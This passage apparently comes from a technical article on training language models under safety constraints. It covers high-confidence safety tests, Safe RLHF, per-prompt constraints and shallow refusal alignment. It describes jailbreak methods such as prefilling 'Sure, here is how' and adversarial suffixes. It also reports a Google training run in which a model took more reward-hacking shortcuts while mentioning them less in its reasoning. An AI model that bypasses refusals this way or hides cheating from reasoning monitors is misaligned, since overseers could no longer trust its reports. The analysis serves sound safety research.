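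*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models. Its safety test puts an upper bound on the average harmfulness of a model's responses, as scored by a second model trained on human judgements. In 30 trials with δ at 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that failed on a large held-out dataset. By the formula for clean tests, 30 trials without a failure allow a failure probability of up to 9.5%, so this result only just supports the guarantee of at most 10%.

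### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers only g. In Chittepu and colleagues' work, g depends on a learned harm score, so the safety test misses any harm that the scoring model misses. Training optimizes against the same score, which may lead it towards those mistakes. An average also lets very harmless responses offset harmful ones, as in the linear relaxation of a fairness rule.

The t-test can fail badly when violations are rare. If a test records only whether each output breaks the constraint and finds no violations, the sample has no spread, so the t-test puts the upper bound on the violation rate at exactly 0%. A network with a true violation rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials this way, when the permitted chance is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error but needs about 1.5 million trials without a violation to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The exact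 formula needs only 3,000, so it is better for yes-or-no constraints.

Some methods add further assumptions. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) assumes access to the best possible adversary, a model that tries to recover a person's group from the processed data. In practice it trains an ordinary model as the adversary, which may miss information that a better one would find.

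Reusing the safety data also weakens the guarantee. After a "No Solution Found" result, an engineer may adjust the settings and test again on the same data. With ten attempts at δ = 5%, the chance of returning a bad network can be as high as 50%. Dividing δ by the planned number of attempts keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but makes each test harder to pass.

Inputs that change after deployment are harder to deal with. Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts stay the same, but note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues that allows for changes in the sizes of demographic groups, provided whoever applies it knows the new proportions or limits on them.

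A certificate based on historical data can fail when the system's own actions change its inputs. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies this problem in a power network controller that decides which possible equipment failures need no detailed check. Reweighting the historical data would require knowing how the controller's actions have changed the network's states, so the method instead tests a fresh sample from the network under the controller.

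Returning no solution is safe only if there is something to fall back on, such as the doctor's existing insulin policy. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not be workable where a new decision is unavoidable. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also satisfies the guarantee. Anyone comparing Seldonian methods therefore needs to know how often each one returned a usable network and how much data it needed.

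## Safety constraints in language models

A company might want its language model never to explain how to empty someone else's bank account, however a user words the request. This is a hard constraint because each response either gives that help or doesn't. No program can compute this exactly, as it could an acceptance rate, because a person or another model has to judge whether the advice would help a thief. Developers therefore have to choose a measurable stand-in for harm before they can train the model to avoid it.

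### From a rule to a training signal

The simplest stand-in is the likelihood of a refusal. The developer pairs each harmful prompt with a stock reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so the log-probability of the whole reply is a sum:

```
log p(reply | prompt)  =  Σₜ log p( tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens )
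```

This sum is a smooth function of the model's weights, so gradient descent can increase it directly. Researchers call this training on example replies "supervised fine-tuning."

Measuring refusal by the likelihood of a stock refusal is strict on harmful prompts and lenient on harmless ones, because the model can also refuse in other words. If the stock refusal has a probability of 90% on a harmful prompt, the model refuses at least 90% of the time. On a harmless prompt, the model may still refuse often even if the stock refusal has a probability below 1%.

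A more flexible stand-in is a cost model, a second network that scores how harmful a response is. People compare two responses to the same prompt, mark the safer one, and label each as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the usual training loss, where c is the cost:

```
loss = −log σ( c(less safe) − c(safer) )  −  Σ log σ( s·c )
       # the sum covers both responses; s = +1 if unsafe, −1 if safe
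```

The first part gives the less safe response a higher cost, and the second pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Training then limits the average cost while making the model as helpful as possible:

```
maximize     average reward  −  β · (distance from the original model)
subject to   average cost ≤ d
```

The reward comes from another learned model, which scores helpfulness. The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ.

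By this stage the developer has made three substitutions: human labels for harm, the cost model for the labels, and an average for the requirement on each response.

### Where the mismatch lies

Common safety training does not use straight-through estimators. Supervised fine-tuning has a true gradient, and reinforcement learning for language models generally uses policy-gradient methods, which are score-function estimators and need no surrogate derivative. In these methods, the model generates responses, cost and reward models score them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored well.

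The usual algorithm, PPO, adds its own surrogate by limiting how far one update can change a token's probability, so its steps don't follow the sampled gradient exactly. Broadly, that gradient is a noisy estimate of the direction that reduces the learned cost. The error PPO adds is probably small compared with the gap between the learned cost and actual harm.

| Earlier lesson | In safety training |
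|---|---|
| An invented derivative can raise the loss | Doesn't apply, unless the model has quantized parts |
| Converting a soft network can change its behaviour | Applies if the model samples its words differently in use than in training |
| A surrogate constraint can hold while the real one fails | Applies to refusal likelihoods and cost models |
| Very low scores can cancel violations in an average | Applies to a limit on average cost |
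| Correct outputs can hide wrong internal concepts | Applies if the model refuses because of wording and not because of harm |
| Passing a weak attack doesn't prove robustness | Applies to wordings and situations absent from training |

Policy gradients also remove one reason for using a soft constraint, because they don't need the derivative of the cost. The cost could therefore be binary, 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and its average would estimate the true violation rate. A graded cost still works better when nearly every response is unsafe, as a graded loss does for the acceptance rule.

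### Safe RLHF and its successors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) originally trained a model against a single reward fitted to people's preferences. *Safe RLHF* (2023) split this into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, and joined them with a Lagrange multiplier λ that rises while the average cost is above its limit. Leaving out PPO's clipping, the signal for each response is

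```
signal = ( reward advantage − λ · cost advantage ) / (1 + λ)
```

An advantage is how far a score is above the usual score for the model's responses. At λ = 0 only helpfulness counts, and at λ = 3 the cost has three quarters of the weight. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as the multiplier λ increases.

*Safe RLHF* updates the multiplier λ from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. The language model and λ therefore both depend on the same surrogate, which Cotter and colleagues set out to avoid. If the cost model rates some kind of fraud advice as safe, λ falls when it should rise. People could instead label a small sample of current responses, and the number they mark unsafe could set λ, but labels would arrive far more slowly than training steps.

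Many later methods changed how the problem is solved but still constrain the average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that handle images as well as text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) cites the memory and computing time that *Safe RLHF* needs for its three models as a drawback. Its method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The paper also describes the limit on expected cost as a relaxation of a limit on the outputs themselves. SafeDPO, another 2025 method, handles the safety constraint with supervised learning.

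*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

Two other successors changed what the constraint requires. Chittepu and colleagues added the held-out safety test described earlier, which bounds the average cost with high confidence. In 2026 some of the same researchers published RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only its mean. This constraint is closer to a rule about individual responses, although a learned model still produces the costs.

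### What an average allows

A limit on average cost is the same linear relaxation used in the fairness work, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If a positive cost means unsafe and the average may be at most 0, six responses at +0.5 and four at −1 meet the limit with an average of −0.1, although 60% are unsafe. With the limit at 0, the penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* would be zero for this batch because it compares the limit with the batch's mean. Taking max(0, cost) for each response before averaging would give 0.3, which exceeds the limit.

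Replacing the cost with a count of violations solves that problem, but the average violation rate still doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. An average of 1% over 1,000 prompts could mean that ten prompts always fail and the rest never do, or that every prompt fails 1% of the time. In the first case, someone who finds one of the ten prompts gets harmful help every time, while in the second they would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

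The failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If ten of the 1,000 training prompts are in a language the model handles poorly, the model can meet a 1% limit on failures by learning to refuse in every other language. Training weights each prompt's violation equally, so the common prompts supply most of the gradient.

### A limit for every prompt

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, published in July, replace the average with a pointwise constraint:

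```
minimize     average task loss
subject to   vᵢ ≤ 0   for every example i     # vᵢ = constraint loss − tolerance
```

Each training example gets its own multiplier λᵢ. The multiplier is soon near zero for a prompt that the model already refuses, but keeps growing for one that it still fails to refuse. A limit on the average gives all examples one shared multiplier, and a fixed penalty gives them all the same constant weight.

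Ordinary Lagrange multipliers can fail when the loss is not convex, as in neural networks. For example, suppose a single weight w lies between 0 and 2, the task loss is −w², and the constraint is w ≤ 1. The best permitted value is w = 1. The Lagrangian, −w² + λ(w − 1), curves downwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range and never at w = 1, whatever the value of λ. If λ is below 2, the lowest point is w = 2, which breaks the constraint. If λ is above 2, it is w = 0, which meets the constraint but has a higher task loss than w = 1.

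An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term that bends the curve back up. Hounie and colleagues use

```
loss = average of [ task lossᵢ + α·max(0, vᵢ + λᵢ/(2α))² − λᵢ²/(4α) ]
λᵢ  ←  λᵢ + η·max( vᵢ, −λᵢ/(2α) )
```

With α = 2 and λ = 2, the loss in the small example becomes −w² + 2·max(0, w − 0.5)², minus a constant. It is lowest at exactly w = 1, where the violation is zero, so λ stays at 2.

Differentiating the squared term shows how hard training pushes on an example's constraint:

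```
weight on example i = max(0, λᵢ + 2α·vᵢ)
```

If α = 1 and λᵢ = 0.4, an example that breaks its limit by 0.3 gets a weight of 1.0. One that meets its limit with 0.1 to spare gets 0.2, and one with 0.2 or more to spare gets zero. An ordinary Lagrangian would give all three a weight of 0.4.

The immediate response to vᵢ matters because the multipliers change slowly. The algorithm updates λᵢ only when example i appears in a batch, so each multiplier changed about ten times during the safety experiment's ten passes through the data, whereas a shared multiplier could change at every step. The squared term probably accounts for a good part of the reduction in violations. The method adds little computation because the forward pass that trains the model also gives the violations.

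### Letting some limits bend

A strict limit on every example is vulnerable to labeling errors. If "How do I kill a stuck process on my laptop?" is mislabeled as harmful, the model has to refuse it while answering nearly identical prompts. The violation may never disappear, and its multiplier would keep growing throughout training.

Hounie and colleagues let each limit move by an amount uᵢ, at a price:

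```
vᵢ ≤ uᵢ,     with β · average of uᵢ²  added to the loss
```

Training determines how much slack each example gets. Squaring the slack penalizes one large violation more than several small ones with the same total. A rule that only required the constraint to hold for 99% of prompts would allow the remaining 1% to fail by any amount. The software doesn't need to store the slack uᵢ, because its effect is the same as shrinking the multipliers. If an example keeps a violation of 0.5 whatever training does, its multiplier levels off at 2β × 0.5, or 10 when β = 10. A larger β penalizes slack more, and as β grows without limit, the constraint approaches the strict version.

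Hounie and colleagues prove that, with slack, the best value of the multiplier problem equals that of the original problem on the training set, even for a non-convex network. The result holds under mild conditions: continuous losses, a task loss with a lower bound, and weights confined to a bounded region. But the proof assumes that the lowest point of the augmented loss can be found, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it. The multipliers also belong to training examples, so a new prompt has none, and experiments are needed to measure how well the limits carry over to new prompts.

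### The safety experiment

Hounie and colleagues first trained Llama-7b, a small open model from 2023, to follow instructions using 1,000 long examples. The resulting model was helpful but not safe. They then trained it further to stay close to this instruction-trained version on ordinary instructions, with two constraints. The likelihood of a stock refusal had to be above one threshold on every harmful prompt, and below another on every ordinary prompt so that the model wouldn't refuse everything. For numerical stability, they set both thresholds on the average log-probability per token.

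In early trials with the PKU-SafeRLHF-30k dataset, the constraints did not generalize to new prompts, so Hounie and colleagues switched to a larger dataset, BeaverTails. They kept only examples that more than two people had labelled unanimously. They took 4,200 examples from each of three categories (violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations) and held out 600 examples in total.

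With a limit on every prompt, the model refused 100% of the held-out harmful prompts. GPT-5.1 judged the model's ordinary answers against the starting model's, and the win rate fell by 5%. An average limit and the other methods lowered the win rate by 9% at the same refusal rate.

They also collected responses to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and scored them with a published cost model. The table shows the share of responses judged harmless and the distance from the starting model on ordinary instructions. A smaller distance means fewer side effects.

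| Method | Distance | Judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO, two settings | 1.4 and 1.0 | 45% and 47% |
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average limit, looser | 0.37 | 53% |
| Average limit, stricter | 5 | 78% |
| Limit per prompt, much slack (β = 10) | 0.09 | 60% |
| Limit per prompt, less slack (β = 20) | 0.12 | 77% |
| Limit per prompt, no slack | 0.2 | 96% |

Results varied between runs by about 30 percentage points under the stricter average limit and by 2 points under the strict per-prompt limit. A developer who trains a model only once may care as much about consistency as about the higher average.

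The paper's main claim is about the tail, the examples that exceed their limits by the most. Hounie and colleagues measured the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples in three tasks: the safety task, ranking search results by relevance and length, and choosing whether to call a software tool, ask a question or decline.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Average limit | Limit per example |
|---|---|---|---|
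| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Choosing whether to call a tool | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing harmful prompts | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The units differ between tasks, so values can only be compared within a row. In the ranking task, neither a tighter average limit nor a heavier penalty reduced the largest violations much. Both mainly improved examples that were already close to their limits or well inside them.

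Violations in the worst 5% of cases became smaller but did not disappear. If the 0.09 is a shortfall in log-probability per token, a ten-token refusal in this group has about 40% of its required probability, compared with about 5% under the average limit.

The strict limit per prompt also kept the model closer to its starting point, at a distance of 0.2, than the average limits did, at 0.37 and 5. But at equal tolerance, any model that meets every separate limit also meets the average one, so on the training data the best model under an average limit can't be further from the starting point than the best model under separate limits. The runs with an average limit must have used a different tolerance, failed to find the best model or generalized worse. Hounie and colleagues argue that a shared multiplier puts too much pressure on prompts that need none. Some of the gain may therefore come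 from easier optimization rather than the stricter rule.

The 100% refusal rate also calls for some caution. By the 3/n rule, zero violations in 600 prompts are consistent with a true violation rate of up to 0.5%. The prompts also served as validation data and came from the same three categories as the training prompts. The software counted a response as a refusal if it began with one of four phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A reply that opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" and then explains how to commit the fraud would therefore count as a refusal. The cost model is a useful second check because it scores whole responses and this training never optimized against it.

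### Refusal in the first few words

Counting refusals by their opening words is risky because safety training tends to act on those same words. In 2024 Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), they found that training could produce apparent refusals mostly by changing the first few tokens of the response. They called this shallow safety alignment.

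*ReviewerToo* (2025), a paper on AI in peer review, includes a sample review that summarizes experiments with Llama-2 and Gemma models. In the experiments, starting a response with the opening words of a refusal made it far less harmful. Several known attacks worked by getting past this opening. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is how", and lets the model continue. Other attacks add a string of odd characters to the prompt, change how the model samples its words, or fine-tune it briefly on harmful examples.

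The likelihood loss itself helps to explain the pattern. For each token, the gradient on the model's score for that token is 1 minus its current probability. Suppose an untrained model gives the tokens of a short refusal these probabilities:

| | I | can't | help | with that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first token accounts for 83% of the total. Once the model starts with "I", it can predict the rest of the response from what it learned in ordinary text, so the loss on those tokens is close to zero. No response in this training data opens with "Sure, here is how", so the loss does not train the model on how to continue after that opening.

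*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar account based on an analysis of training. Gradients are strong at early positions in a response and progressively weaker at later ones, so safety learning stays incomplete in the later part, where the model keeps some of the base model's preferences. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written makes them vulnerable to more than attacks on the first words, since a response that begins as a refusal may not end as one.

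*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects several findings from other researchers who have looked for refusal inside the network. One group traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Another found that as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety. Work from 2025 and 2026 also separates recognizing harm from acting on it, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply. This is roughly the reverse of the reasoning shortcuts in rule-trained networks, where the output can be right even though the concepts behind it are wrong.

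*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that these results are consistent with shallow alignment in the models and settings tested, but notes that they don't show that training changes only a model's style, or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Finding a few components that control refusal shows that some refusal behaviour is modular, but a model's wider knowledge of what harms people may be located elsewhere.

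### Moving the decision

Qi and colleagues proposed training the model to recover after it starts a harmful response. Each example pairs a harmful prompt with a response that begins with a few harmful tokens and then switches to a refusal. This adds the missing contexts, where a refusal is unlikely and the gradient therefore strongly raises the probability of its first token. According to the review in *ReviewerToo*, this and their other remedy measurably improved robustness against a range of attacks.

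*Rethinking Deep Alignment* takes a related approach that aims to complete the learning ordinary training left unfinished at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* goes further and calls for a link between recognizing harm and recovering from it at any point in the response. It notes that an earlier defence, which raised the probability of safety disclaimers during generation, protected only the first few tokens to save computing time.

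*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) keeps the intervention early but changes its content. The model first writes a short assessment of the conversation, then a decision, then its answer. The difference between the safety-trained model and one without safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The paper argues that this stops a refusal's opening words from being the single weak point.

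Part of that weakness may remain. The two models converge after the decision, so an attacker who could write both the assessment and a favourable decision would probably face something close to the untrained model. The defence therefore depends on who controls that part of the text. If the company's software controls it, prefilling the answer gains an attacker little. But anyone who can download the model's weights can write that part themselves.

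### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct, which makes it tempting to train the reasoning itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October account of its safety work, describes what happened when one training run accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

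Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and this number rose by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The 61% drop was in the words, and it was much larger than the drop in the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned at all.

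This is an example of surrogate exploitation in which both the constraint violations and the surrogate were tracked. The hard constraint was that the model must not cheat, while the surrogate included whether it talked about cheating. Training on that surrogate can reduce talk of cheating without reducing cheating itself. It also made the model's reasoning less useful for detecting cheating, as the share of shortcuts it revealed fell from nearly nine in ten to fewer than two in three.

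In a similar Google run without visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes the cause fairly clear. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Cheng also reports that Gemini models generally control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do, which might make such mentions easier to train away. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

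Developers who want to use a model's written reasoning as a check have to leave it out of the reward, just as statisticians keep test data out of training. They can still penalize shortcuts in the finished solution, for instance with hidden tests that a program can't pass by cheating.

### The case for training on surrogates

Safety training is still useful despite these problems. In the experiments of Hounie and colleagues, the share of responses judged harmless rose from 60% to 77% and then to 96% as the penalty on slack increased, with little variation between runs. The judgments came from a model that took no part in training, so merely exploiting the surrogate would not have produced this improvement. The safety-tested models of Chittepu and colleagues also met their harm limit on held-out data.

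An imperfect surrogate can still be worth using. Most users aren't attackers, and a model that refuses nearly all plain requests for help with fraud prevents some fraud even if prefilling its answer bypasses the refusal. But an accurate description of the result should say that a cost model classified 96% of the model's responses as harmless, because there is no evidence that the model never helps with fraud.

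Reinforcement learning against a cost model may also matter less than the amount written about it suggests. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties in Gemini seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning apparently contributed less. The team had expected otherwise, and warns that the result may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. If it does hold more widely, the choice of example responses for fine-tuning deserves at least as much scrutiny as the cost model.

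Judgement may also generalize better than fixed rules. Training on stock refusals teaches a model what to write after a certain kind of prompt. A model that has learned why its developer refuses to help with fraud could apply that reason to a scheme that the writers of the training data hadn't anticipated. It could also answer a bank employee's question about how such schemes work. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a step in this direction called deliberative alignment, in which the models reason about the company's safety policies before responding to a risky prompt. *ShallowDefend* does something similar on a small scale with its written assessment.

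The argument is plausible because the failures above mostly come from training on a narrow sign of safety, such as an opening phrase. But training judgement also requires a person or another model to grade the responses, and the model being trained could learn to write reasoning that sounds responsible to that grader. Google's accidental experiment shows what may happen if the grade also covers the reasoning.

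A fair comparison would train two copies of one model with the same data and computing time, one on stock refusals and the other on reasoning about the policy. Testers would then count harmful responses and needless refusals on categories of request that neither copy had seen. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, because a model can look safer just by helping less.
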